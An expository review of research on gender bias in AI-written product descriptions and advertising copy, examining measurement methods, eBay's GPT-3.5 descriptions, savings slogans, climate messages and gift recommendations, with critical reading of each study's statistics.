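The formula assumes that every use of a word is independent, which is often untrue of machine-written copy. If a model repeats "durable" three times in each description that includes it, the 80 uses come from about 27 descriptions, and the z-score without a prior falls from 4.27 to about 2.5. Testing every word separately also produces false alarms. In a vocabulary of 2,000 words, up to about 100 could pass the threshold in one direction or the other by chance.

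Finding no marked words is weak evidence that a model treats two groups alike. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) applied the method to shopping suggestions from GPT-4o and found no significant words for Latino shoppers. They suggest that the model may have no specific bias about this group or may have been trained on too little text about it. A simpler possibility is that the study's 45 sets of suggestions for Latino shoppers were too few to detect a moderate difference.

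### Measuring the distance between two vocabularies

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) expresses the whole difference between two vocabularies as one number. The inputs are P and Q, which give each word's share of all the words in the men's and women's copy. The calculation averages them into a third distribution, M, and measures how far each is from that average:

JSD = ½ × (sum of P × log₂(P/M)) + ½ × (sum of Q × log₂(Q/M))

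The sums run over every word. The result is 0 if the two sets use all words at the same rates and 1 if they have no words in common. Words can also be ranked by how much each one contributes to the result. "Durable" has shares of 0.006 and 0.002, which average 0.004, and it contributes about 0.00075. "Windproof" contributes 0.00025, and the calculation doesn't require a prior.

Words that appear only once inflate the total divergence, which makes it easy to misread. Together, a thousand words that each appear once in one set and never in the other add 0.05, over 60 times as much as "durable". Product copy contains many such words, so even two random samples from the same catalogue will have a divergence above zero. To account for this, researchers can shuffle the descriptions between the two sets many times, recalculate the divergence each time, and check whether the real figure is larger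 than nearly all the shuffled ones.

Cheng and colleagues used JSD and a classifier only to check their marked words, and the three methods picked out many of the same words. This agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but it doesn't rule out the effect of product mix. All three methods would pick out "waterproof" as a men's word if a shop sold more men's raincoats.

### Asking people

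People still have to decide which differences amount to bias. Annotators usually answer fixed questions about many texts, such as whether a description contains a stereotype. Expert reviewers read fewer texts but write comments, so they can point out problems the fixed questions don't cover. Kelly and colleagues used both methods, but only one annotator labelled each eBay description, so there is no way to know how often a second would have agreed. All 20 annotators also described themselves as White, which makes their labels a poor basis for judging how copy portrays other groups.

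When several people label the same texts, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot conversations, warns that kappa gives odd results when nearly every text gets the same label. Suppose two people read 100 descriptions and each flags five as biased, with no overlap. They agree on 90 per cent of the texts, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero.

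*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) reports negative values on a similar measure for ratings of model-written replies to stereotypes. Because the raters mostly agreed, it attributes these values to most labels falling in one category. That may well be right for those ratings, but the same explanation would be misleading in the invented case, where the two readers agreed only on descriptions they both passed and never flagged the same one. If biased copy is rare, a shop should also report how often its reviewers flag the same texts.

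### Asking a language model

People cannot read millions of descriptions, so researchers increasingly use language models to check them for bias. The model receives a definition of bias, some examples and a text, and returns a label or a score. Kelly and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck the descriptions that their annotators had flagged. One of them then read 200 that GPT-4o had passed and found no bias in any. That is a good sign, but with a sample of 200, up to about 1.5 per cent of the descriptions GPT-4o passed could still be biased.

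Recent studies mostly find that models and people agree well when the question is fairly concrete. In *FairI Tales* (2025), which covers stereotypes about Indian identities, models and people agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. *AccessEval* (2025) reports kappas of 0.80 to 0.87 for disability bias, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and two human annotators labelled 150 responses, and the model agreed with each annotator nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

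How often models agree with people about bias varies with the question, even within one study. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) had two models and four people label stories for gender bias. The models matched most of the people 82 to 86 per cent of the time on which character had the higher status, but only about 69 per cent on who the main character was.

A model can appear to agree with people more closely than they agree with one another. In *DyMT-ESB*, agreement was 0.74 among the annotators and 0.79 between the model and their majority vote. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives a likely reason for a similar result: averaging several people's scores removes their individual quirks, so the average is easier for a model to match. After seeing the model's reasoning, the *DyMT-ESB* annotators also accepted many of the labels they had first disagreed with. The model may have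 been right, or a confident explanation may have swayed them, and the researchers sensibly left this second round out of their main measure.

A model's bias scores are safer to use for ranking texts than for measuring how biased one text is. A model that scored every text one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's scores rose with the model's but covered a narrower range. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a general test of 54 models, found 36 whose scores correlated strongly with people's, but only 27 of those also passed a stricter test of agreement.

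Persuasive tone seems harder to judge than stereotypes. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026), two models rated how differently paired climate messages addressed men and women, or different age groups. The models gave the same rating for only 25 to 69 per cent of the pairs, depending on the question. Their ratings correlated weakly to modestly (0.21 to 0.35) with those of a person who read 160 pairs, though one reader is a limited basis for comparison.

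Islam also found that rule-based edits more than halved the gender gap on a score based on counts of assertive verbs, words of certainty and commands, but three models rated the edited messages as differing more in tone than the originals did. Matching the word counts may therefore not make a shop's copy seem any more equal to readers.

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to compare messages written for women and men, then repeated each comparison with the order reversed. The scores were consistent in 75 per cent of cases for personal messages and 81 per cent for political arguments, so they averaged the scores from the two orders. Replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the overall pattern, which suggests that GPT-4o was not just reacting to gendered terms. A second model produced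 a similar pattern, and human annotators saw the main differences in the same direction.

Using a second model to check copy offers little protection if both models have the same bias. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) reports an experiment in which models chose the more persuasive of two advertisements that differed only in the race or gender of the person shown. Models that could see the images consistently favoured White people, often citing qualities such as elegance. If a shop used one of these models to check whether its advertisements were equally persuasive for every ethnic group, the model's preference could create a false gap or hide a real one, so people from the groups concerned would have to check a sample.

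Typos can also mislead a model that is judging bias. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina, and asked four models whether each answer favoured one person or neither. They then added typos to about three words in ten. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the people 240 times and did the reverse twice. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, with 30 changes one way and 24 the other. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the new choices matched a stereotype, so the experiment shows unwarranted side-taking more than prejudice. Even so, because sellers make more typos than language models do, a judging model that is sensitive to typos could find too much bias in the sellers' copy and make machine-written copy look better than it is.

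## Gender bias in eBay's machine-written product descriptions

The fullest evidence on real machine-written product descriptions comes from eBay, where Kelly and colleagues combined several of these methods. Annotators and a language model first did an open search of 10,000 descriptions for possible bias, and four experts commented on those that remained. The researchers used the comments to define six kinds of gender bias, then estimated how common these were in text from two models eBay had used, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and an unnamed model that eBay had trained further on shopping data.

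### From 10,000 descriptions to 120

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 descriptions, all written by GPT-3.5, from English-language listings in September 2023. Clothing, shoes and accessories made up 22 per cent of the sample, sports cards and memorabilia 16 per cent, and toys 10 per cent. Only 32 descriptions were for baby goods.

Twenty annotators, who evaluate AI-written text full time for an e-commerce company, read the sample in July and August 2024. They answered five questions about each description: whether the seller's input linked the item to a group of people, and whether the description contained hate speech, stereotyping, exclusionary norms or any other potential bias. To miss as little as possible, the researchers told the annotators to flag anything doubtful. The annotators flagged 7,527 descriptions, about three in four.

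Kelly and colleagues blame misunderstandings, such as the annotators' objections to lines about baseball fans, but the instructions may have encouraged some of these misunderstandings. In one worked example, the researchers labelled a description of a men's bicycle as stereotyping because it linked men with commuting and a love of cycling. An annotator following that example had good reason to flag the lines about baseball fans too. The counting rule may also have inflated the total, because a "yes" to any question flagged a description. Read literally, that rule includes the first question, for which the right answer is "yes" for almost any garment with a department, whatever the model wrote.

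Four experts could not review 7,527 descriptions in detail, so the researchers first used GPT-4o to screen the descriptions. They asked it about one kind of bias at a time, added examples to prevent the annotators' mistakes, and told it to answer "yes" in ambiguous cases. GPT-4o kept 120 descriptions, or 1.6 per cent.

GPT-4o discarded 7,407 descriptions as unbiased. One of the researchers checked 200 of these and found no bias, but the miss rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. GPT-4o could therefore have missed about 110 biased descriptions, nearly as many as it kept. Nobody rechecked the 2,473 descriptions that the annotators had cleared.

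The study's phrase counts suggest that the search missed a good deal. In a separate random sample of GPT-3.5's descriptions from the same month, the researchers found "designed for women" and similar phrases in 8.6 per cent of those for clothing, shoes and accessories. At that rate, the original 10,000 should contain about 190 such descriptions. Exclusionary claims about body size should add roughly another 100, with some overlap. Some of these may be among the descriptions the annotators cleared. More probably, GPT-4o and the researcher who checked its work both accepted many of the phrases, because "designed for women" looks harmless in a description of a women's shoe.

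These misses barely affect the rates, which come from other samples. They matter more for the list of categories, because the experts would never have seen a kind of bias that GPT-4o reliably misses. The same company made GPT-4o and the model whose text it was checking, so both may fail to recognize the same kinds of bias.

The experts worked in diversity and inclusion or in AI red teaming, which means trying to provoke a system into bad behaviour. Each reviewed a different set of 30 descriptions. The researchers expected this to take one to two hours, or two to four minutes per description. The experts also remarked on religion and skin colour, but most of the problems they found concerned gender, so the researchers restricted their categories to gender.

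Nobody flagged any hate speech in the 10,000 descriptions, and an automatic scoring tool found none. When the researchers fed the models titles chosen for their profanity, up to 2 per cent of GPT-3.5's descriptions and 3 per cent of those from eBay's model were toxic for some inputs, mostly because they repeated words from the title. In at least one worse case, included in the annotators' instructions, a description of an old issue of *Playboy* applied a sexual insult to women, although the seller's title contained none. The researchers took such samples from real output, so GPT-3.5 could evidently produce an insult unprompted, if very rarely.

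### Six kinds of bias in two models

Kelly and colleagues estimated rates from a random sample of 50,000 descriptions by each model. The GPT-3.5 descriptions were from September 2023, and those by eBay's own model were from July 2024.

| Kind of bias | What the researchers measured | GPT-3.5 | eBay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | Clothing descriptions with phrases such as "fits most women" | 10.1% | 14.3% |
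| Exclusion by gendered address | Clothing, shoe and accessory descriptions with phrases such as "made for men" | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Assumed buyers | Descriptions that brought a gender into a gender-neutral listing | 43 of 50,000 | 45 of 50,000 |
| Advertised features and associated activities (two kinds, one test) | How often a classifier guessed the gender in the input, for 50 chosen products | Over 90% | Over 90% |
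| Calls to action | Descriptions of men's goods compared with women's goods | 27.0% and 21.5% | 24.2% and 21.3% |

eBay's model used the size phrases and the gendered phrases more often than GPT-3.5 did. That fits the suspicion that further training on shop text makes a general model more biased. But the two samples are ten months apart and contain different goods, and eBay may have changed its prompt in between, so the comparison is weak evidence about training.

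### One garment for all shapes and sizes

A clothing listing on eBay is usually for a single second-hand garment, so the size is one of the most useful facts in it. Both models tended to turn the size into a selling point. One description described a size L as comfortable "for all shapes and sizes", and another recommended a medium dress to women of all ages and sizes. Descriptions of stretchy denim and adjustable waistbands included similar claims.

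The phrase "for all shapes and sizes" is false when it describes a single medium dress, though it would be friendly and more or less true in a shop that stocked the dress in every size. A woman who cannot fit into the dress may reasonably conclude that the writer did not have her in mind.

Kelly and colleagues describe these claims as most common in copy for women, but their appendix gives little support for that. With eBay's model, the phrases appeared in 14.3 per cent of women's clothing descriptions and 14.2 per cent of men's. With GPT-3.5, the shares were 10.7 and 9.4 per cent, a difference that chance could explain (z ≈ 1.5). By this count, the bias affects unusually large or small men about as often as women, and has more to do with body size than with gender.

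However, the phrase list may miss a real difference. The reviewers noticed that descriptions of women's clothes often mentioned the wearer's "curves", which is not on the list. Counting the word in both sets of descriptions would have been easy, but the paper doesn't report a count.

### Copy addressed to one gender

The researchers' second category covers copy that names a product's intended users in a way that excludes others, such as "designed exclusively for men" on a hat. Besides the phrases in the table, they counted gendered words such as "ladies" and "boy" in descriptions of clothing, shoes and accessories. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.90 of these words per description, and eBay's model averaged 1.99.

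The rate of two gendered words per description is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a shopper looking for a women's coat expects to read "women's" somewhere on the page. The count of exclusive phrases has a related weakness, since "designed for women" may just describe the cut of maternity jeans. The complaint is strongest for goods anyone can use, like the hats and pyjama pants the reviewers picked out, but the paper doesn't give a separate rate for those.

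Another count covered phrases that name two genders, such as "men and women" or "moms and dads", which leave out non-binary people. GPT-3.5 used them in 10.6 per cent of descriptions of baby items, 6.1 per cent for toys and 3.1 per cent for sporting goods. eBay's model used them in 11.0, 6.0 and 2.2 per cent respectively. If baby items were as rare here as among the first 10,000 descriptions, each baby figure rests on only 17 or 18 descriptions.

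Researchers disagree about whether phrases like "boys and girls" are a problem. In their study of Amazon listings, Pessach and Poblete classed titles with those words as inclusive, while Kelly and colleagues count the same words as exclusionary. "For boys and girls" includes girls, unlike "for boys", but it leaves out some children and has no advantage over "for children". A shop that controls its model's wording therefore has little reason to keep it.

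### Buyers whom nobody mentioned

The models sometimes added gender to listings that didn't mention it, such as by describing a baby bottle as being for "any mom". The example reviewers pointed out most often was "man cave", which the models used for decorations such as beer signs and car posters.

The researchers counted these cases by searching for gendered words in product categories where the seller's input includes no gender or department. They got fewer than 150 matches per model, then removed false ones, such as summaries of film plots. That left 43 cases for GPT-3.5 and 45 for eBay's model. The descriptions targeted women or girls for dolls, jewellery, microwaves and baby supplies, and men for tools, flasks, beer signs and decorations with basketball or motorcycle themes.

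The choices are about as stereotyped as they could be, but the researchers call them relatively rare, at less than 0.1 per cent of all descriptions. That figure is a poor guide to how often a model assumes a gender when the product leaves it open. The 50,000 descriptions include clothes and other goods that already had a gender, which left the model nothing to assume. Leaving out clothing, shoes and accessories only raises GPT-3.5's rate from about 0.09 to 0.11 per cent, but the remaining goods include many coins, stamps and trading cards, and mothers are seldom relevant to those. They are relevant to baby goods, but there were probably only about 160 of these. If ten of GPT-3.5's 43 cases were baby goods, it assumed the buyer's gender in about one in 16 baby-goods descriptions. The paper doesn't break the cases down by product, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

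The search also seems to have covered less than the full 50,000. Going by the toy figures, each sample should contain about 300 toy descriptions with phrases like "boys and girls". The search words included "boys" and "girls", yet the researchers got fewer than 150 matches across all categories, so they must have skipped the paired phrases or left out most of the toys.

The word list also has gaps. It includes "mom", "grandpa" and "dude" but not "wife", "husband", "daughter" or "son", so a description calling a microwave the perfect gift for your wife would not have counted. "Mum" is missing too, although some categories in the first sample, such as "Home, Furniture & DIY", look British.

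### Tough jeans and flattering jeans

The reviewers noticed that the models promoted women's clothes by describing how the wearer would look, and men's clothes by describing the qualities of the garment. One description of women's clothing used the phrase "turn heads everywhere you go", while one of men's jeans mentioned comfort and durability. GPT-3.5 recommended a floral maxi dress to anyone wanting "a touch of sexy". The seller had supplied the brand, size, length and strap type, but nothing about how the dress would look to others.

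The garments in these examples differ, which may explain part of the contrast. Kelly and colleagues ruled this out with 50 counterfactual pairs, and their classifier still told the two versions apart more than 90 per cent of the time.

The words that gave the gender away for one pair of children's jeans were:

- Boys: "adventure", "toughest", "lasting"
- Girls: "dressy", "fashion", "silhouette", "flattering"

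The jeans were the same, so the difference must come from what the model associates with boys and girls. The researchers found the word "silhouette" especially worrying because it draws attention to a child's body.

Activities differed in the same way. For a pair of sunglasses, "outdoor activities", "beach" and "hiking" were associated with men, and "running errands", "lounging" and "town" with women. The researchers interpret this as men being outdoors while women lounge at home or run errands. That interpretation fits the words only loosely, because women also leave the house to run errands or go into town, and people who lounge in sunglasses are usually outside. The contrast looks more like one between nature and the town, though nothing about the sunglasses justifies that difference.

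The results from the pairs are the study's best evidence that gender itself changes the copy. They do not show how common the problem is, because reviewers had already singled out descriptions of these products. A random sample of fifty products from the clothing department would have represented ordinary listings much better.

The results also don't show how large the differences were. The researchers list the most predictive words without their frequencies, so "silhouette" may have appeared in most of the girls' descriptions or in one out of 20. They also don't say whether they tested the classifier on products that were absent from its training data. If the training data included other descriptions of the same jeans and sunglasses, the classifier could have done well by learning separate cues for each product. In that case, the 90 per cent would show that descriptions of each product differed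 by gender, but not that they differed in the same way across products.

There is no rate for objectifying language. The conclusion that the models overemphasise women's appearance depends on the reviewers' comments and on the words from these pairs. It is plausible, particularly as Amazon sellers made many of the same associations in 2022, but a count of "flattering" and "turn heads" across the 50,000 descriptions would have supported it much better.

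### "Order today"

The experts noticed how often the models repeated stock phrases such as "order these jeans today", which prompted the researchers to compare the genders. None of the experts had noticed that the models used calls to action more often for men's products than for women's. GPT-3.5 included one in 27.0 per cent of descriptions for men's products and 21.5 per cent for women's, a gap of 5.5 percentage points (z = 4.63). The gap for eBay's model was 2.9 points (z = 2.25). Both gaps are statistically significant, but the difference between them is not and could be due to chance.

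Judging from the scores, the researchers appear to have compared roughly 2,600 descriptions per gender for GPT-3.5 and 2,100 for eBay's model. Those figures are close to the numbers of clothing items in the two samples, so the comparison probably covers little besides clothes.

The gap in calls to action in the listings is real, but its cause is uncertain because the researchers did not control for the product. Men's and women's clothes on eBay are different goods at different prices, and a model might be more likely to write "get these today" about trainers than about a wedding dress. The paper does not report how often calls to action appear in the 25,000 paired descriptions by each model, which would have shown whether the gap remains when the product is the same.

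The phrase list is another possible source of error. It includes "order now" and "why wait" but not "elevate your wardrobe", which also encourages the reader to buy and opens two of the women's descriptions printed in the appendix. If the models used that phrase mostly for women, the total amount of encouragement may have been closer to equal between men and women than the figures suggest. The researchers also did not test whether the extra calls to action increased sales.

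### What the eBay figures leave out

The study covers one platform and one language. It also covers only two genders, because eBay sorts all clothing into men's and women's departments and the researchers wanted inputs that the models would receive in practice. A clothes shop with a unisex department could get different copy from the same model.

A more serious gap is that Kelly and colleagues don't compare the models' descriptions with ones that sellers wrote themselves, which they leave to future research. Sellers may also write that a dress fits everyone. Without a sample of their text, nobody can say whether the models made eBay's copy more biased, less biased or only more uniform.

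They also don't say how often sellers changed the machine's text before posting it. According to eBay, more than 95 per cent of the sellers who tried the tool in 2023 used its descriptions, but that figure includes edited ones. An eBay executive told Digital Commerce 360 that the text could be "a little flowery" and that editing it was up to the seller. Some sellers may have removed some of the bias when they cut the flowery language.

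eBay has changed its models and its listing tool since then. It originally used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure service. *LiLiuM* (2024) describes a family of language models that eBay built to end its dependence on outside suppliers. Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce*, present a later family, e-Llama, for which eBay took Meta's Llama 3.1 models and trained them further on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of specialised data. Meta released Llama 3.1 only in late July 2024, so e-Llama almost certainly did not write the July descriptions in the study. A LiLiuM model could have, but the researchers don't identify theirs.

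eBay's current tool for sellers writes descriptions from photographs. Morton reports that eBay was extending it to more sellers in November 2026, and that in tests it worked better than the old version but still identified products inconsistently. No published figures show how often its descriptions contain any of the six kinds of bias.

### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on a 2026 model or on another shopping platform. Outsiders would find it difficult to repeat the part that used real listings. Digital Commerce 360 reported in 2023 that eBay did not label machine-written descriptions for shoppers, so a researcher collecting pages from the site could not reliably tell which descriptions a model had written. The paper includes the phrase lists and the prompts for GPT-4o, but not the prompt eBay used to produce the descriptions. The counterfactual test would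 be much easier to repeat. Anyone with access to a current model could write a similar prompt, enter the same jeans once for boys and once for girls, and compare a few hundred results.

The most similar test on another platform comes from Amazon researchers. In *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance*, Sagae, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched Amazon for products using 382 combinations of adjectives, product categories and groups of people. After cleaning, they had 7,047 rows covering 5,145 products. They gave Llama 3.2 11B, a fairly small model from 2024, each product's name, category and features and asked for a description of at most 125 words. An automatic classifier scored the descriptions for offensive or sexual language.

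Descriptions of products found by searching for women scored significantly higher for sexually explicit language than those for other groups, although their overall toxicity was about average. This resembles the objectification that eBay's reviewers described, but the experiment cannot separate the model's effect on the wording from that of the products. The prompt did not name the group, and the search categories included lingerie and sexual wellness, for which some sexual vocabulary is accurate.

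Sagae and colleagues had the sellers' own descriptions for comparison, which the eBay study lacked. The sellers' descriptions of the women's products were also more sexually explicit, which suggests that the model was at least partly following the material it received. The comparison is imperfect because some of those sellers may have used a language model too.

*Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Oses, Muñoz-Garcia and Consuegra-Ayala, 2025) tested how three AI systems describe fashion images when the request doesn't mention gender. GPT-4o and Grok frequently assigned a gender anyway, while Copilot's captions were more often neutral. Grok made the fewest errors, but it assigned a gender even when the image was ambiguous. eBay's older models seldom assumed a buyer's gender when they wrote from a typed title and a form. Although captions are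 not sales copy, these results suggest that listing tools that start from a photo may assume one more often.

Tests from 2026 show that newer models still make these associations, though on other tasks. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Fable 5, between May and July to see whether they inferred a writer's gender from 17 pairs of phrases that contrasted, for example, dolls with action figures or pink with blue. Bias was common but varied greatly between models, so a result for one model, such as GPT-3.5, is a poor basis for predicting the bias of the model a shop uses now.

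Pauli and colleagues ran the recent test closest to sales writing. They had 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, write persuasive messages to women and men. All 13 used persuasive language differently for women and men, in stereotypical ways. But those messages had a named audience, which makes them more like targeted advertisements than a listing for a pair of jeans.

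## Slogans and messages written for a named audience

When an advertiser names the audience, any bias lies in what the model adds to the request. If its slogans for a bank offer women beautiful savings and men a better return, the model has added an assumption about what each group wants from a bank.

### Slogans for a savings product

Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, asked ChatGPT for slogans for a savings product, changing only the audience named in the request. They used 16 audiences defined by gender, age, marital status, income or education, plus "any individual" as a baseline, and collected about 100 slogans for each, or about 1,700 in total. They did not name any ethnic group, whereas Xu and colleagues did in their tests of shopping suggestions.

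The paper prints one slogan for each audience, including these four:

| Audience | Slogan |
|---|---|
| Any individual | "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" |
| A man | "Savings made easy, man-style!" |
| A woman | "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" |
| A non-binary person | "Save with Confidence, Embrace Your Unique Journey!" |

"Man-style" is clumsy, but it does little more than name the audience. The slogan for women goes further, since nothing in the request suggested that women want their savings to be beautiful or that they lack power. Any of these slogans could be untypical of its 100, so the researchers also counted words from four lists. The lists covered empowerment ("confidence", "thrive"), finance ("investment", "dividends"), benefits and features ("rewards", "cashback") and terms specific to a type of customer ("family", "luxury"). They then calculated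 a "relative bias" for each audience and list:

relative bias = (listed terms found for the audience ÷ number of terms on the list) ÷ (listed terms found for all audiences) × 100

| Audience | Empowerment | Financial | Benefits and features | Customer-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.5% | 1.43% | 1.48% | 1.01% |
| Women | 14.0% | 5.71% | 5.92% | 4.02% |
| Non-binary people | 3.5% | 1.43% | 1.48% | 1.01% |

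Yilmaz and Ashqar conclude that the model stresses empowerment more for women. The printed slogan fits that conclusion, but the table is poor evidence for it. On all four word lists, women's figures are four times men's, and the figures for men and non-binary people are identical. The three age groups always have a ratio of 5:3:2, and the three income groups 6:3:1. Separate counts of four kinds of words would almost never produce such exact proportions. Perhaps some common factor, such as the amount of text collected for each group, multiplied all the counts.

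The formula can't produce the largest figure either. The empowerment list has 34 terms, so even if every one had appeared in the women's slogans, their relative bias would be 1/34, or 2.9 per cent. "Support", "growth", "ambitious" and "tailored" each appear on two lists, so one word can raise two scores. "Savings" is on the financial list, so a slogan scores there simply by naming the product.

The researchers also compared each audience with the baseline using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test compares the shares of slogans in the two sets that have at most a given number of listed terms, and takes the largest gap across all such numbers. If 60 of 100 general slogans and 40 of 100 women's slogans had no empowerment terms, the gap would be at least 0.20. With samples of this size, a gap above about 0.19 is statistically significant.

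The paper's description of these comparisons associates financial and benefits terms more with men than with women, but its table shows figures four times higher for women. The only finding common to the two analyses is that women's slogans had more empowerment terms than men's, and neither gives a reliable estimate of the size of the difference.

### Climate messages and the Persuasion Bias Index

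*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) measured how forcefully models address men and women. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote messages of about 50 words urging people to support either clean energy or fossil fuels. In the simpler condition, the prompt gave only the audience's gender and age group and the side to take, and the models wrote 48 messages in total. In the other condition, the prompt also gave an American region and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy, and the models wrote 1,320 messages, or 220 per gender from each model.

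Without the added context, the models used more "agentic" words, such as those about ambition and assertiveness, in messages for men than in those for women. The odds ratio was about 4 for GPT-4o and Mistral and 1.4 for Llama, but each model wrote only 16 messages.

With context, the nouns that leaned most towards men in GPT-4o's messages included "market", "adventure" and "patriot", while those for women included "comfort", "home" and "tradition". Llama's list for men had many words like "guy", "dude" and "bro", which address the audience named in the prompt. The adjectives are more telling, with "smart" leaning towards men in both models, "warm" towards women in GPT-4o's messages and "beautiful" towards women in Llama's. Llama also used "independent" and "empowered" more for women, against the stereotype.

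Islam's Persuasion Bias Index adds up three parts:

- agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)
- certainty = (certainty words − hedges) ÷ (certainty words + hedges)
- imperatives = 0.1 × number of commands

High-agency verbs present someone as acting or in control. Certainty words include "will" and "must", and hedges include "may" and "could". Consider two invented lines for a savings account:

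1. "Build your savings today and you will beat your target."
2. "You may need a cushion one day, and this account could build one."

If "build" and "beat" count as high-agency verbs and "need" as a low-agency one, the scores are:

| Line | Agency | Certainty | Imperatives | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1 | (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0 | (0 − 2) ÷ 2 = −1 | 0 | −1.0 |

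Replacing "could" with "will" in the second line would raise its index from −1 to 0, so a single word can matter a great deal in a short text. For the messages with added context, the averages were:

| Model | Messages to men | Messages to women | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.119 | −0.006 | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| Mistral Large | 0.229 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.41 |

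The gap for GPT-4o is about 0.3 standard deviations. A model could produce a gap this large by replacing the only hedge with a single certainty word in about one of every nine messages to men. Mistral's gap could easily be due to chance.

Certainty was the only part that differed significantly in all three models, and it was always higher in messages to men. Agency differed significantly only in GPT-4o's messages. Commands were slightly more common in messages to women, though only Mistral's difference was significant. Calls to action on eBay showed the opposite gap.

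The certainty score has a serious weakness, because Islam counts "can" as a hedge. One of Mistral's messages to women includes "let's lead the charge" and "Together, we can power progress", and it gets the lowest possible certainty score, though few readers would hear any doubt in it. If the models write "together, we can" more often to women, part of the gap comes from the language of teamwork, which may still be a stereotype but isn't the same as addressing women less confidently.

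Islam concludes that added context amplifies the differences between groups. The study didn't test this for persuasion, because 16 messages per model were too few for the index and Islam calculated it only for the longer set.

The direction of the result may carry over to product advertising, since Pauli and colleagues found stereotypical differences in persuasive language on other subjects in all 13 models they tested. The size of the gap is less likely to carry over, because energy is a political issue in the United States and a theme like patriotism may introduce ideas about men and women. A product advertisement can instead describe fabric, price and size. Islam accepts that consumer advertising may differ, and did not measure whether anyone found the messages persuasive.

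### When the model guesses the audience

A model may also infer a gender from the way someone writes. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body, tested this with GPT-5 in two linked experiments. In the first, ARF researchers had the model write 600 requests for a list of birthday gifts. They specified how feminine or masculine half of the requests should be. For the other half, they did not mention gender and instead varied traits such as warmth, politeness and hedging, which earlier research associates with women's speech.

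ARF (2026) then gave 120 of these requests back to GPT-5, along with 20 written by ten men and ten women. None stated the recipient's gender. GPT-5 suggested more gifts for the home, such as blankets and candles, when a request was more feminine, and more books, media and specialty gifts when it was more masculine. In its descriptions, "cozy" and "luxury" appeared more often for feminine requests and "durable" for masculine ones, much like the eBay contrast between flattering and tough jeans.

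Some of this may be repetition, as one feminine request printed in the first report asks for a "chic, cozy" list, and GPT-5 may have returned the user's own word. "Cozy" is also in the name of the Barefoot Dreams CozyChic throw, which accounted for 21 of the 28 blankets it recommended. The requests that people wrote are better evidence because nobody designed them to sound masculine or feminine. Men's requests led to more recommendations for travel gear, games and electronics, but ten people of each gender are too few to generalise from.

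ARF also found that GPT-5 gave prices less often in reply to feminine requests, but only when the researchers had varied the style without mentioning gender. The gap did not appear for requests that people wrote. In the one pair of such requests that ARF prints, only the feminine one asks for a price range, which would have produced the opposite gap.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested more carefully whether models simply imitate the style of a request. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and words like "we", all of which women use more often on average. Four older models generally answered requests in this style in plainer language, and their replies were less formal. The complexity of the request explained at most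 34 per cent of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's replies, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Adding a man's or woman's name made no such difference. So even if a shop removes names from its prompts, the copy may still vary with how each seller writes. However, the study did not involve writing advertisements, and a seller's style has less chance to affect the copy when a tool starts from a photograph.

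In languages with grammatical gender, changing one letter can change what a model recommends. *Beyond Names* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommended science and technology courses less often when Italian word endings were changed from masculine to feminine.

Naming the recipient of a gift can also change what a model suggests. *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations* covers 1,279 gift queries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1. The models named fewer brands for women at Christmas but slightly more at Valentine's Day, so the effect of gender depended on the occasion. Home of Direct Commerce's *Gender-specific words cause brands to vanish in AI recommendations* reports that the Kindle appeared in every list for a "wife" and in none for a "husband". That difference is hard to defend as tailoring, since both husbands and wives read. The study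 comes from Rankfor.AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

### Job advertisements

An employer who asks for a carpenter names no gender, but the model may associate the occupation with one. Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) took the title of *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* from an advertisement that GPT-3 began with "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed". They generated 5,400 advertisements for 15 jobs and scored them by how often the text used words that earlier research associates with men. Real advertisements for the same jobs scored 15.4 per cent lower.

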